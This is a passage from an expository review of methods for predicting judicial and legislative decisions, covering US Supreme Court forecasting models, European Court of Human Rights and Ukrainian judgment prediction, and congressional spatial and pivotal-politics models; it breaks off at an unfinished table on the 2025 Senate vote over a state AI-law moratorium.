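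When the membership stays the same, the researchers add five trees to the existing forest each term. When a justice joins or leaves, they discard the forest and grow a new one. They train the new forest on the decisions of every earlier bench, so the forecasts can still reflect how other justices have handled similar cases. A new justice has no voting record, so the program either marks the values as missing or fills in a historical average. The researchers retrain only once a year, so the newcomer's votes cannot affect the forecasts until the following October.

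The 2014 version, which covered 1953 to 2013, also included the party of the appointing president and a rating of each justice's ideology at nomination. These and other background facts about the justices and the Court accounted for 4.4% of the model's predictive weight, compared with about 23% for the features of the case. Most of the rest came from trends in past behavior. The president's party adds little once a justice has a voting record, because the record contains much of the same information, but it may be much more useful for predicting a new justice's votes.

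Katz and colleagues report that their accuracy for a given justice usually settled after a short learning period. John Paul Stevens was an exception, because he was hard to predict at first and gradually became easier. Rehnquist was another. They predicted him fairly well until he became chief justice in 1986, when their accuracy began to decline almost immediately. A chief justice who votes with the majority decides who writes its opinion, which gives him a reason to join majorities he might otherwise have opposed. If Rehnquist did this, his preferences could have stayed the same while the way he turned them into votes changed. But Antonin Scalia joined the Court at the same time, so it is hard to be sure that Rehnquist's new role caused the decline.

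The forest didn't consistently beat the ten-term baseline until after the Civil War. Its performance fell again under John Roberts, who became chief justice in 2005, and it did worse than both the ten-term baseline and the constant guess of "reverse." Four seats changed hands between 2005 and 2010, after eleven years in which none had, so the new members are an obvious possible cause. But Katz and colleagues couldn't tell whether the Court's dynamics had changed systematically.

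The forest's errors also suggest that much of its accuracy came from how often the Court reverses. In the 7,700 cases of the 2014 version, it identified 91% of the reversals but only 29% of the decisions to affirm. Its overall accuracy was 69.7%, compared with 66% for always guessing "reverse".

### Placing a justice who has not yet voted

A process model deals with O'Connor's departure by moving people along a line. Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn, two of the researchers behind the 2002 contest, had just published the standard method for placing the justices on one, in *Dynamic Ideal Point Estimation via Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2002). It resembles the voting model set out earlier, but a justice's ideal point can drift:

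θ(this term) = θ(last term) + a random change.

Each justice's estimate therefore starts a term where it ended the last one, and the new votes then move it. *Comparing Ways of Obtaining Candidate Orderings from Approval Ballots* (2024) notes that this makes the scores smooth over time, and that they use only the votes, not who joined whose opinion. Quinn still computes the scores, and contributed those for the 2025 term to Epstein, Martin and Nelson's *Provisional Data Report*.

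In 2002 O'Connor was the fifth most conservative of the nine justices, and Kennedy was the fourth. When Alito replaced her, a forecaster only had to know that he was to the right of Kennedy to conclude that Kennedy would become the fifth and therefore the pivotal member. Roberts had taken Rehnquist's seat a few months earlier, but both were conservatives, so the middle of the Court didn't change. A process model could predict both effects before either new justice had cast a vote, and Kennedy was then the usual swing vote until he retired in 2018.

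This isn't enough to predict Kennedy's vote, which also depends on where the two possible outcomes of a new case lie on the line. The direction of the lower court's ruling helps to place them, but *Grutter* and *Gratz* show that it is a crude guide. Stiglitz (2026) warns in *The Predictable Court* that the remaining justices may also vote differently in a new coalition, which would violate the premise that a change in one part of the process leaves the others unchanged.

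A new justice's position has to be estimated from something other than votes. For *Ideological Values and the Votes of U.S. Supreme Court Justices* (1989), Jeffrey Segal and Albert Cover collected editorials about each nominee from four newspapers, written between nomination and confirmation, and coded the paragraphs as liberal, moderate or conservative. The score is the number of liberal paragraphs minus the number of conservative ones, divided by the total, so it runs from −1 to 1. For the justices from Earl Warren to Kennedy, the score correlated at 0.80 with the share of liberal votes they cast in civil liberties cases.

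That correlation corresponds to about 64% of the variation between justices, which is a lot for a measure based on newspapers. But it concerns voting rates over whole careers in one area of law, and predicting how a new justice will vote next month is harder. Some of the misses were also large. The editorials portrayed Harry Blackmun as a conservative, but he ended up as one of the Court's most liberal members. Unlike a score fixed at nomination, Martin and Quinn's scores can reflect changes in a justice over time, but only after the votes are in.

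A more recent appointment, Ketanji Brown Jackson's in 2022, suggests that the length of a justice's record isn't the main difficulty in predicting their votes. Stiglitz trained a language model on decisions up to the 2023 term, including Jackson's first two terms, and tested it on the next term. It predicted 86% of Jackson's votes, the same as for Sonia Sotomayor, who had been on the Court since 2009. It predicted only 70% for Amy Coney Barrett, who had served four terms, and 67% for Alito, who had served throughout the training period. These figures are rough because each is based on only 55 or 56 votes, but Jackson was easy to predict because her views are clear and consistent. Her appointment also made little difference to the outcomes, since she replaced a fellow liberal, Stephen Breyer, and is seldom the pivotal member.

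### Predicting the ninth vote from the other eight

In *Justice Blocks and Predictability of U.S. Supreme Court Votes*, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2011) predicted one justice's vote from the other eight votes in the same case and the record of earlier cases. They used the first 150 suitable cases of each bench from 1953 to 2004 and report an accuracy of 83%, which seems far better than that of either the trees or the forest. Their method sorts justices and cases into blocks and averages over all possible ways of drawing them. If one group of justices has usually voted together in a certain kind of case, the eight visible votes suggest what kind of case this is, and the record then suggests which group the ninth justice belongs to.

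Their baseline follows the majority of the other eight and tosses a coin if they are tied. It was right 71% of the time. In 5–4 cases it did much worse, for a simple reason. Five times in nine, the hidden vote belongs to the majority, so the other eight split 4–4 and the coin is right half the time. Four times in nine, the hidden vote belongs to the minority, the others split 5–3, and the rule is always wrong. Its expected accuracy is

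5/9 × 1/2 + 4/9 × 0 = 28%,

which is what Guimerà and Sales-Pardo found. Their own method got 77% of these votes right. That is good evidence of stable alliances on the Court, and since no single five-member coalition formed in as many as half of the 5–4 decisions, the alliances are more complicated than a simple split between left and right.

But people outside the Court normally learn all nine votes together, when the Court announces its decision. Someone who knew eight votes beforehand would usually know the winner too, except in a 4–4 split. Katz and colleagues therefore call the method "partially predictive" at best. It also needs a record of the ninth justice voting alongside the other eight, which a newcomer doesn't have.

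### Crowds and oral argument

Forecasters can legitimately use much of what happens between the filing of a case and its decision. In 2009 Josh Blackman, who co-wrote the random forest paper, founded FantasySCOTUS, an online game in which anyone can predict the justices' votes and revise their predictions until the decision. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017), in *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions*, analyzed six terms of the game, with 7,284 players and 425 cases. They tried more than 275,000 ways of combining the predictions, such as counting only players who had predicted enough cases or had been accurate in the past. The best method got 80.8% of cases right. Each method used only information available at the time, but the researchers identified the best one afterward, so a forecaster choosing in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

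The period included Scalia's death in 2016, more than a year with an empty seat, and the arrival of Neil Gorsuch. People can adapt to such events before a new voting record builds up, because they can read about a nominee or listen to the first few arguments. The crowd also kept changing, and only six players took part in all six terms.

Kirill Muzyka, who won FantasySCOTUS for the 2024 term, described his approach in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025). He listened for friendly questions, because justices press both sides on weak points but rarely help the side they will vote against. When the argument was unclear, he relied on a justice's earlier decisions and general philosophy. He found Jackson's questions clearer than Breyer's, which made prediction somewhat easier. Under the game's scoring rules, his 4,840 points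 mean he predicted 484 of 495 votes correctly. This is so far above any other result in the literature that it is hard to interpret.

Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019), in *Improving Supreme Court Forecasting Using Boosted Decision Trees*, used oral arguments in a statistical model that builds decision trees one after another, each fitted to reduce the errors that remain. The model correctly predicted 74% of cases from 2005 to 2015. But they split the cases into training and test sets at random, so the model could learn from other cases in the same term as the one it was predicting. Stiglitz objects that cases in a term share influences, such as the public mood or relations among the justices, that a real forecaster wouldn't know in advance. The 74% is therefore probably too high an estimate of the model's accuracy for a future term.

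### The 2024 and 2025 terms

Stiglitz avoided this problem by training only on earlier terms. He fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open-weight language model, on briefs, lower-court rulings and argument transcripts from 2010 onward, and tested it on the 56 cases of the 2024 term. He also reran two older methods on the same term.

| Forecast for the 2024 term | Votes correct | Cases correct |
|---|---|---|
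| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% |
| Trees in the style of 2002, trained on cases since 2010 | 68% | 72% |
| Random forest of Katz and colleagues | 68% | 75% |
| The same forest, using only facts known at argument | 68% | 73% |
| Stiglitz's language model | 74% | 82% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 81% | 76% |

The older methods still produced forecasts after the Court's membership changed. They predicted votes slightly better than the constant guess did, but barely improved on it for case outcomes. Stiglitz also tried the original 2002 design, which uses only decisions by the current nine justices. Those justices had sat together for just two terms, and this version correctly predicted 66% of votes and 70% of cases. Including older decisions by partly different benches helped a little.

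The language model got five more cases right than the constant guess of "reverse." It predicted that the Court would affirm in nine cases, seven of them correctly, and predicted "reverse" in the rest. Coin tosses would get seven or more of those nine right about 9% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy runs from roughly 70% to 90%, so one term can't establish that it is better than the crowd, or even than the constant guess. Language models can also have the outcomes of decided cases in their training data. The version that Stiglitz fine-tuned came out before the term began, but he used other language models to extract features from the briefs, and it is harder to rule out that their training data included some of the outcomes.

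The evidence from individual votes is stronger because there are about 500 of them. The model's Brier score for votes was 0.17, about a quarter better than the 0.23 that would have come from giving every vote a 65% chance of reversal. Stiglitz compares the model's score with the 0.35 from predicting "reverse" with complete certainty, but few forecasters would be that confident.

The crowd predicted more votes correctly than the model but fewer cases, much as the experts did against the trees in 2002. Both correctly predicted 75% of the 5–4 cases and 89% of the 6–3 cases. They did worst on the ten 7–2 cases, of which the model got six right and the crowd five. Many 6–3 decisions divide the six conservatives from the three liberals, while 7–2 decisions often split the justices along other lines. In *Thompson v. United States*, the Court considered whether a law against false statements also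 covers misleading ones. The model predicted that Alito and Clarence Thomas would vote to uphold the conviction, presumably because they seldom side with criminal defendants. Both voted to reverse, possibly because they care about the literal text of statutes.

Blackman wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that new appointees had made the Court more predictable, with fewer votes in doubt in most cases. The crowd's scores give this only limited support. They fell from 83% in the 2023 term to 76% in the 2024 term, although the same nine justices sat in both. A term has fewer than 60 cases, so chance could easily produce a drop of that size, and a similar change after a new appointment would be just as hard to interpret.

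In the 2025 term, oral argument was a good guide to the outcome in some cases and misleading in others. On the morning of the argument over President Trump's tariffs, traders on the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi gave the government about a 40% chance of winning. By the end of the argument they gave it about 25%, and the government lost in February 2026. But in *Chatrie v. United States*, on police requests for the location records of phones near a crime, reporters left the argument expecting the Court to side with the police. The Court then ruled 6–3 that obtaining the defendant's records was a search under the Fourth Amendment (Feldman 2026, *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*).

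*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested four language models from 2025 on every case argued that term. Much of the models' accuracy on votes came from the justices' usual ideological alignment rather than analysis of the particular case. The models predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow, technical grounds. A process model that places the justices on a single line would be prone to the same mistake. It can identify the pivotal member of a divided Court, but in these cases the justices were deciding questions that didn't divide them in the usual way.

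## Courts predicted from text: the European Court of Human Rights and Ukraine

Forecasters of the US Supreme Court can use a database in which legal experts have coded hundreds of facts about each case. Few other courts have such a database, but many publish their judgments, so researchers have tried to predict outcomes from the text. They have often studied the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The court usually sits in chambers of seven judges and publishes documents from several stages of a case.

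Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, describe an earlier model by three of them, Masha Medvedeva, Michel Vols and Martijn Wieling. It averaged 75% accuracy across nine articles of the Convention. The program splits the text of a case into words and phrases of up to four words, then gives each phrase a weight:

weight = share of the text × (log₁₀(number of cases / number of cases containing the phrase) + 1).

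If "torture" appears three times in a 1,000-word text and occurs in 10 of 10,000 cases, its weight is 0.003 × (3 + 1) = 0.012. The weight of a word that appears in every case is equal to its share of the text. The program then learns a coefficient for each phrase, positive if the phrase points to a violation. To make a prediction, it multiplies each phrase's weight by its coefficient and adds up the results. In cases on the right to life, "Chechen Republic" pointed toward a violation and "Bosnia and Herzegovina" away from one. Neither place name is a legal reason, and these correlations could disappear if different complaints started arriving from those places.

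The researchers used equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The Court's real decisions are much more lopsided. Among the cases on the right to an effective remedy, for example, the Court found a violation in 1,230 and no violation in 170, so always predicting "violation" would have been right 88% of the time.

### Predicting later cases from earlier ones

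The 75% came from training and testing on a random mix of years. For the three articles with the most cases (on torture, fair trials and private life), the average was 77%. The researchers then trained the program on cases up to 2013 and tested it on cases from 2014–15 and 2016–17. They also trained it on cases up to 2005 and tested it on cases from 2016–17. Average accuracy in these tests was between 58% and 68%, and it fell as the gap between the training and test years grew.

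Training on less data doesn't explain the loss in the tests that started from 2013, because a model trained on equally few cases from mixed years did almost as well as the original. Less data may explain part of the loss over the ten-year gap, where the program had only 112 training cases on torture.

The researchers suspect that the issues changed, especially in private life cases, since the Convention's article on private life also protects correspondence and people now correspond in new ways. But judges also left, and the Court's reading of the law developed. The design can't separate these causes because the program had no information about which judges sat on each case. The mixed-year test may also have been too easy, as Kaufman, Kraft and Sen's random split probably was, because complaints about the same prison could end up in both the training set and the test set. Part of the apparent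 loss in accuracy would then not be due to changes at the Court.

### What a judge's name reveals

The three researchers also predicted outcomes from the surnames of the judges on each case alone, and were right 65% of the time. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) takes this as striking evidence that the judge's identity matters.

But the surnames also contain information about the case. The judge from the accused state always sits on the chamber. Suppose the Court hears equally many cases against two countries and finds a violation in 70% of one country's cases and 30% of the other's. Even if every judge would vote the same way on the same facts, a model given only the national judge's name would be right 70% of the time. In practice, judges also hear cases against other countries, which weakens this signal. The names also indicate roughly when the Court decided the case.

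The data recorded only what the chamber decided. Lech Garlicki, the Polish judge, sat on 44 of the cases about effective remedies, and 38 of them ended without a violation. He could have dissented in all 38. To learn about his preferences, we would need his own votes, or a court that assigned cases to judges at random.

A new judge's surname doesn't help the program predict decisions, because the program has no coefficient for a name it has never seen. The court had 47 seats at the time, and judges serve a single nine-year term, so it replaced about five judges a year. The researchers tested the surnames only on cases from different years mixed together, so we don't know how quickly the 65% accuracy would fall as judges changed.

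Zambrano's own study comes closer to isolating the effect of the judge. It covers 18,937 rulings, from 10,306 cases, in which French appeal courts decided where a child should live after the parents separated. A language model extracted facts such as what each parent had asked for and whether they lived near each other. Zambrano then trained a separate model for each of 13 judges with more than 300 rulings, and a general model on 11,975 rulings by other judges. The study uses pseudonyms for the judges because reusing judges' names to predict their decisions is a crime in France, punishable by up to five years in prison.

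The scores are *macro-F1*. For each possible outcome (here mother, father or shared), F1 combines the share of the model's predictions of that outcome that were right with the share of cases with that outcome that it found. Macro-F1 averages this over the outcomes, and 100 is perfect. The best judge-specific model scored 92.85 and the best general model 82.63, but this exaggerates the difference. The 92.85 is the highest of 78 scores (13 judges, three algorithms and two ways of balancing the training data) and comes from only 63 rulings, all by the judge "Orillon." With the other way of balancing, the same algorithm scored 86.54 for Orillon, while the general model scored 88.59 on the same rulings.

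Averaging Zambrano's results over all 13 judges gives a fairer comparison:

| Algorithm | Judge's own model | General model on the same 13 judges | General model on its own pool of judges | Judges whose own model did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 85 | 79 | 82 | 13 of 13 |
| Boosted trees | 82 | 79 | 83 | 9 of 13 |
| Support vector machine | 83 | 77 | 81 | 9 of 13 |

Knowing the judge therefore raised scores by three to six points. The general model had no rulings by these 13 judges in its training data, so its scores also suggest how well it would predict a new judge's rulings. It scored three to four points lower on these judges than on its own pool.

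Even these modest differences may not come from the judges' preferences. Most of the 13 judges sat in a single court, so their models may have learned local practice. The test rulings also seem to have been a random fifth of each judge's total, chosen without keeping siblings' cases together. If siblings usually go to the same parent, a judge's own model could have learned some answers from a sibling's case in the training data. The general model had no such advantage with these judges. Because the split ignored dates, the study also can't show whether a judge's habits last.

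The family's requests mattered much more than the judge. French judges may rule only on what the parties request. When Zambrano removed the parents' requests and the child's preferences, the general random forest's score fell from 79 to 61.

### Text that gives away the answer

Courts write their judgments after reaching a decision, so the text may reveal the outcome, a problem researchers call *leakage*. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) points out that many studies "predict" a verdict from text that includes it. Leakage can also be subtle. Researchers have reported accuracy of 97% or more for France's highest civil and criminal court, but Zambrano notes that the court introduces the appellant's argument with one stock phrase when it will reject the appeal and another when it will overturn the ruling.

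Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling removed the Court's reasoning and used mainly its account of the facts. This helps, but *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) explains that judges usually settle the facts only when they reach judgment. They may leave out facts that turned out not to matter.

Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured how far summaries of 33,158 UK Employment Tribunal claims leak the outcome. The summaries were written to exclude it, yet human readers found hints of it in about a quarter of the test claims. Of the 5,000 three-word phrases available to one model, a language model flagged 200, such as "respondents failed to," as giving away the result. A model that used only those 200 phrases predicted outcomes better than law PhD students who had read the same summaries.

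When Watson and colleagues removed the 200 phrases and retrained the model, it did almost as well as before. They conclude that the texts also contain legitimate signals. That is plausible, but other giveaways may have remained, since even the two legal experts who checked a sample of phrases agreed only 73% of the time.

### Forecasting cases that are still pending

Forecasters can get around leakage by using documents that the Strasbourg court publishes before it rules. When the Court takes a complaint seriously, it often sends the government a summary of the alleged facts with a list of questions. It publishes this document, called a *communicated case*, often years before the judgment. *JURI SAYS* (Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, 2020) used 4,929 of these documents to build a website that forecasts the Court's decisions. Every month the system retrains on all earlier cases and predicts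 the new month's decisions. Its reported accuracy was 75%, though the 2021 follow-up by Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues puts it at around 70%.

That follow-up tested three algorithms on the same cases twice, once using the communicated document and once using the facts in the final judgment. The table shows the range of their accuracy and a baseline calculated from the number of violations.

| Year of decision | Always "violation" | Communicated document | Facts from the judgment |
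|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 60% | 66–68% | 78–87% |
| 2019 | 58% | 61–67% | 79–92% |
| 2020 | 67% | 60–65% | 56–62% |

In 2018 and 2019, real forecasts, made from the communicated document, beat the baseline by 3 to 9 points, while predictions from the facts in the judgment beat it by up to 34. Shortening those facts to the length of the communicated document made little difference, so Medvedeva and colleagues suspect that the Court words them to fit its ruling. But the communicated document gives only the applicant's side, so some of the gap must come from what the government said later, which is evidence a forecaster doesn't have yet.

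In 2020 every model did worse than always predicting "violation." The researchers had trained the models on equal numbers of each outcome, which put the models at a disadvantage in a year with many violations, but that doesn't explain why the best accuracy using the facts in the judgments fell from 92% to 62%. Medvedeva and colleagues checked the length of the texts, their vocabulary, the mix of countries and the Court's policies, but none explained the drop. Accuracy fell much less for forecasts from the communicated documents, so the change may have been in how the Court wrote its judgments rather than in how it decided cases.

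JURI SAYS retrains monthly, so decisions by new judges and on new kinds of complaint soon enter its training data. This is sensible for forecasting, but it makes it impossible to tell how much either change would have reduced the model's accuracy without retraining.

*How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues, 2026) partly separates the effect of a changing mix of cases from the effects of other changes. The researchers built models to predict how much the Court awards victims for suffering, using cases up to 2021, and tested them on later cases. They divided the later cases into 1,000 that together resembled the earlier mix and the remaining 1,897. Their best model was off by an average of €8,143 on the first group and €10,797 on the second. Awards in the second group were also harder to guess, but the model's advantage over always predicting the median award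 still fell from 16% to 7%. An unfamiliar mix of cases therefore seems to make the predictions less accurate. The remaining errors could come from new judges or new law, and the matching covered only features the researchers had recorded.

### Ukraine before and during the war

Ukraine's courts went through much larger changes. Ovcharov (2026), in *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, studied 428,000 civil and commercial decisions from three periods:

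- 2008–2013, before the war
- 2014–2021, when Russia annexed Crimea, Ukraine lost courts in occupied territory and a 2017 reform changed the judicial system
- 2022–2026, under full-scale invasion and martial law

He trained language models on the facts section of decisions from one period and tested them on all three. The models had to predict whether the court granted a claim, dismissed it or granted part of it. These are the macro-F1 scores for the smaller general-purpose model:

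| Trained on | Tested on 2008–2013 | Tested on 2014–2021 | Tested on 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2013 | 67.2 | 55.2 | 46.9 |
| 2014–2021 | 69.2 | 64.1 | 48.4 |
| 2022–2026 | 69.3 | 65.6 | 60.3 |

Ovcharov emphasizes that the prewar model lost 20.3 points between the first period and the last. A larger model lost 27.2. But the last period was harder to predict even for a model trained on it, which scored 60.3. About 7 of the 20 points therefore come from harder cases, and the other 13 from using an outdated model. For the larger model, 9 points come from harder cases and 18 from the model being outdated.

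Ovcharov also trained the smaller model on Swiss court decisions before the prewar Ukrainian ones. This raised its scores in all three periods, to 71.4, 65.0 and 50.1. It also reduced the loss between the first period and the second from 12 points to 6, but the loss between the first and the last was still 21.3 points. Ovcharov concludes that the extra training doesn't reduce the decline over time, which is true only of the wartime cases. Models pretrained on legal texts lost only 11 to 12 points by the last period, mainly because they started with lower scores.

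The wartime model predicted prewar cases better than the prewar model did. Ovcharov attributes this to recent decisions drawing on old rules as well as new ones, while prewar decisions contain nothing about martial law. The prewar model's score fell most on dismissed claims, which he attributes to new wartime grounds for dismissal. That would be a change in the law, but he didn't test this explanation against others. The models had no information about the judges, and the war surely changed which disputes reached court. He also used equal numbers of each outcome in the two later periods, so the results can't show whether courts became more likely to dismiss claims.

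Another study by the same author, *Temporal Decay of Co-Citation Predictability* (Ovcharov, 2026), gives some evidence that a change in mix isn't the whole explanation. It measured how predictable it is which articles of law Ukrainian courts cite together. Predictability fell by a third even for a fixed set of articles. It fell by more than half in civil law, around the time of the 2017 reform, but was stable in criminal procedure. However, the study predicted citations rather than outcomes, and the disputes behind those citations may have changed.

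Leakage is also possible, since the facts sections come from finished decisions. A simple word-count model scored 86.5 within the prewar period, far above the language models, and Ovcharov thinks it may have picked up explicit statements of the outcome. If courts changed how they draft decisions, such a model would get worse even if the judges decided cases as before.

Further training recovered most of the lost performance. The larger model scored about 42 on wartime cases when trained only on prewar decisions, and about 61 after further training on the two later periods in order. It also became slightly better at prewar cases. But this required 240,000 additional decisions, half of them from the wartime period.

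## The US Congress: predicting votes after control changes hands

At the courts in Strasbourg and Ukraine, the judges, the law and the mix of cases all changed together. The US Congress offers a somewhat cleaner test, because control of a chamber changes hands on a known date and the public record shows how each member voted before and after.

### Placing members and bills on a line

The voting formula given earlier belongs to the *spatial model*, the standard process model of a legislator's vote. The simplest version, which Clinton (2012) sets out in *Using Roll Call Estimates to Test Models of Politics*, leaves out the random noise. A member with ideal point x votes yes if

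|x − y| < |x − n|,

where y is the policy that results from a yes and n the policy that results from a no. The *cutpoint* lies halfway between them, at (y + n)/2, and a member there would be indifferent. Members on one side of it vote yes and members on the other side vote no.

Suppose current policy is at 20 on a scale from 0 (no regulation of AI) to 100 (very strict regulation), and a bill would move it to 60. The cutpoint is then 40, so a member at 45 votes yes. If the sponsors toughen the bill to 90, the cutpoint moves to 55 and the same member votes no. In the earlier formula, the cutpoint is −α/β.

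Past votes show where members sit along a line, but not where a new bill will split them (its cutpoint) or which end will support it. Forecasters can estimate both from the bill's text, its sponsors or the answers of language models playing the legislators.

Members' estimated ideal points may also change when control does. Clinton explains that if party leaders press a member to vote their way, her votes reflect x + p, where x is her own view and p is the effect of the pressure. A member whose own view is 50 might vote like someone at 58 while her party's leaders run the chamber, then move back toward 50 when they lose it. We can't separate x from p using the votes alone.

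### Training on four Congresses and testing on the next two

Kornilova, Argyle and Eidelman (2018), in *Party Matters*, tested how well vote-prediction models carry over from one two-year Congress to another. Earlier researchers had used bill texts to place new bills, but had always trained and tested their models within a single Congress. Kornilova and her coauthors trained theirs on 1,718 bills from 2005 to 2012, then predicted votes on 360 bills from 2013–14 and 382 from 2015–16. They left out the roughly 42% of bills on which fewer than 1% of members voted no, because most of these dealt with routine matters such as naming post offices.

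The models extend the spatial model by representing each legislator with 25 numbers instead of one. They convert the words of a bill into another 25 numbers, multiply the two lists number by number, take a weighted sum and convert it into the probability of a yes vote. Some models also use the shares of a bill's sponsors who are Republicans and Democrats. One gets those shares but the same meaningless text for every bill, so it can learn only how each legislator tends to vote on bills from each party.

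The figures for 2005–2012 come from holding out a fifth of the data at a time and training on the rest.

| Information about the bill | 2005–2012 | 2013–14 | 2015–16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always guess "yes") | 68.3% | 65.9% | 61.1% |
| Full text | 81.5% | 68.3% | 57.9% |
| Summary | 81.1% | 77.6% | 69.8% |
| Sponsors' party | 80.9% | 82.3% | 67.1% |
| Full text and sponsors' party | 85.1% | 82.4% | 69.9% |
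| Summary and sponsors' party | 86.0% | 82.7% | 71.9% |
| The same, with a network that also reads short phrases | 86.2% | 83.6% | 71.0% |

Within the training years, the full text predicted votes slightly better than the sponsors' party did. In 2013–14 the full text was barely better than always guessing "yes," and in 2015–16 it was worse. The sponsors' party alone predicted votes better in 2013–14 than it had in the training years.

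Kornilova and colleagues blame agenda selection. About 75% of the bills that reach a vote have a sponsor from the party in power, so bills on the same topic have a different slant when the other party is in charge. Suppose a Democrat votes for 90% of Democratic health bills and 30% of Republican ones. When three-quarters of the health bills come from Democrats, she votes yes on 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 75% of them. When three-quarters come from Republicans, she votes yes on 45%. She hasn't changed her mind, but a model that uses only the topic will still predict 75%. For a model that includes the sponsor's party, the new agenda changes only the distribution of inputs.

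This explains why sponsors help, but not why the full text did so much worse than the summaries. Bills contain dates and references to recent laws, which may have let the model infer which Congress a bill came from, and so which party was in charge. Such clues would help within the training years but be useless or misleading afterward. The paper didn't test this. The summaries remained fairly useful in 2013–14, when their lead over always guessing "yes" fell only from 13 points to 12, and the best combined model kept its lead of about 18 points.

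The test was also easier than predicting votes right after a change of control. Republicans controlled the House and Democrats the Senate in 2013–14, as they had in 2011–12. The training years included both Republican and Democratic majorities in the House, where most of the votes took place. A forecaster with data from only one party's time in power would have less evidence.

Every model did much worse in 2015–16. The best model's lead over always guessing "yes" fell to 11 points, and the lead of the model using only the sponsors' party fell from 16 to 6. Kornilova and her coauthors point to a split among House Republicans, where a conservative bloc called the Freedom Caucus challenged the party's leaders and helped force out the Speaker, John Boehner. Predictions based on the sponsors' party worsened the most, as they should if the majority is split, because a Republican sponsor no longer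 guarantees Republican votes. But Republicans had also just taken the Senate, and the training data were two years older, so the split may not be the only cause.

A split like this is difficult for the spatial model too. Suppose Republican leaders propose a compromise that moves policy slightly to the right. The model predicts that members on the far right will vote yes, but they may vote no alongside the Democrats in the hope of a better deal. No single cutpoint separates the two sides of that vote, and a model fitted to many such votes will place the rebels among the moderates.

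The researchers tested only legislators who were in the training data, so the votes of new members cannot have caused the decline. The 2015–16 results are therefore useful evidence about a change in how existing members vote. They don't show how well any of these models predicts the votes of newly elected members, and accuracy for a whole chamber after an election would probably be lower.

### Pivotal politics

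Predicting members' votes on a bill is only part of predicting whether it becomes law. Members introduce nearly 20,000 bills in each two-year session, according to Kornilova and her coauthors, and very few get a vote. In 1998 the political scientist Keith Krehbiel proposed a process model, usually called *pivotal politics*, of which policies can change. *Lawmaking and Roll Calls* (Clinton 2007) gives a simplified version in which the median member, the one in the middle of the chamber, proposes a change to an existing policy. The change passes unless someone with the power to block it prefers the existing policy.

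In the Senate, 41 members can block most bills by filibuster, which means refusing to end debate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If the president will veto any tightening of AI rules, a bill to tighten them needs 67 Senate votes, while a bill to loosen them needs 60. When senators are ranked from most to least supportive of strict rules, the tightening bill depends on the 67th senator. The loosening bill draws its votes from the other end of the ranking, so it depends on the 41st.

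Suppose the 41st senator is at 55 on the scale from 0 to 100, the median senator at 50 and the 67th at 30. No policy between 30 and 55 can change, and political scientists call this range the *gridlock interval*. If current policy is at 20, the median senator would like to move it to 50, but the 67th will accept nothing above 40, because 40 is as far from her own position as 20 is, so the bill passes at 40. If current policy is at 5, she would accept anything up to 55, so the bill passes at 50.

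An election can give the Senate a new majority without changing what can pass. If the median senator moves from 50 to 65 but the 67th senator moves only from 30 to 33, a policy at 35 does not change.

In a rival model, the majority party's leaders are gatekeepers who allow a vote only if their party will prefer the result to current policy. If the chamber's median is at 50 and the majority party's ideal point is 30, the leaders block any change to policies between 10 and 50. When the other party takes over, with an ideal point of 70, the blocked range becomes 50 to 90. The policy at 35 can now move to 50, even if the chamber's median hasn't changed. The two models therefore make different predictions about whether a change of control matters for a policy in that position. Gatekeeping could also explain the change in slant that Kornilova and her coauthors found.

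Clinton lists five works that support the pivot model (including Krehbiel's own), four that support gatekeeping, and one that finds little support for either. He objects that most such tests estimate ideal points from all recorded votes, even though those votes depend partly on the agenda that the theories try to explain.

Under the pivot model, no bill can become law if the pivotal senators disagree about it. His own test uses only votes that passed bills to estimate ideal points, so if the model is right, these senators should have the same ideal point. But he found a clear gap between their estimates in all eleven Congresses between 1967 and 1989. The gatekeeping model failed a similar test in all seventeen Houses between 1967 and 2000.

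The test is strict, as Clinton admits, because a few exceptions are enough to reject a model. Depending on the Congress, at least 1% to 28% of successful Senate votes had an estimated cutpoint where the pivot model doesn't allow one. A forecaster could accept a model that is wrong 1% of the time, but not 28%. In every Senate he studied, the winning side averaged at least 67 members. That fits a model in which bills need more than a bare majority, but Clinton doubts that it is strong evidence, since large majorities could have other explanations. These results don't show how often the model would correctly predict whether a bill would pass. Since most bills fail, it would have to beat a baseline of always predicting failure.

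### The 99–1 vote on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed a tax and spending bill that included a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing most of their AI laws. The Senate can pass this kind of budget bill without a filibuster, but under the Byrd Rule every provision must concern the budget. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made compliance with the moratorium a condition of federal broadband money (Inside Global Tech, 2025).

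On June 21 the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, accepted the revised provision. It now needed only a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, so the 53 Republicans could pass it without the seven or more Democrats they would otherwise have needed. Anyone modeling the procedure should have sharply raised their estimate of the moratorium's chances that day, but a prediction based only on senators' parties would not have changed.

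Opponents could still try to strike the provision from the bill. The Democrats and the independents who sit with them had 47 votes, so they needed four Republicans for a majority. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Parliamentarian Rules in Favor of AI Moratorium* (2025) named three Republican senators with concerns about the ban: Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Ron Johnson. A fourth, John Cornyn, doubted that it would pass. The table reconstructs what a forecaster could have predicted from this information on June 23.

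| Forecast | Votes to strike | Moratorium |
|---|---|---|
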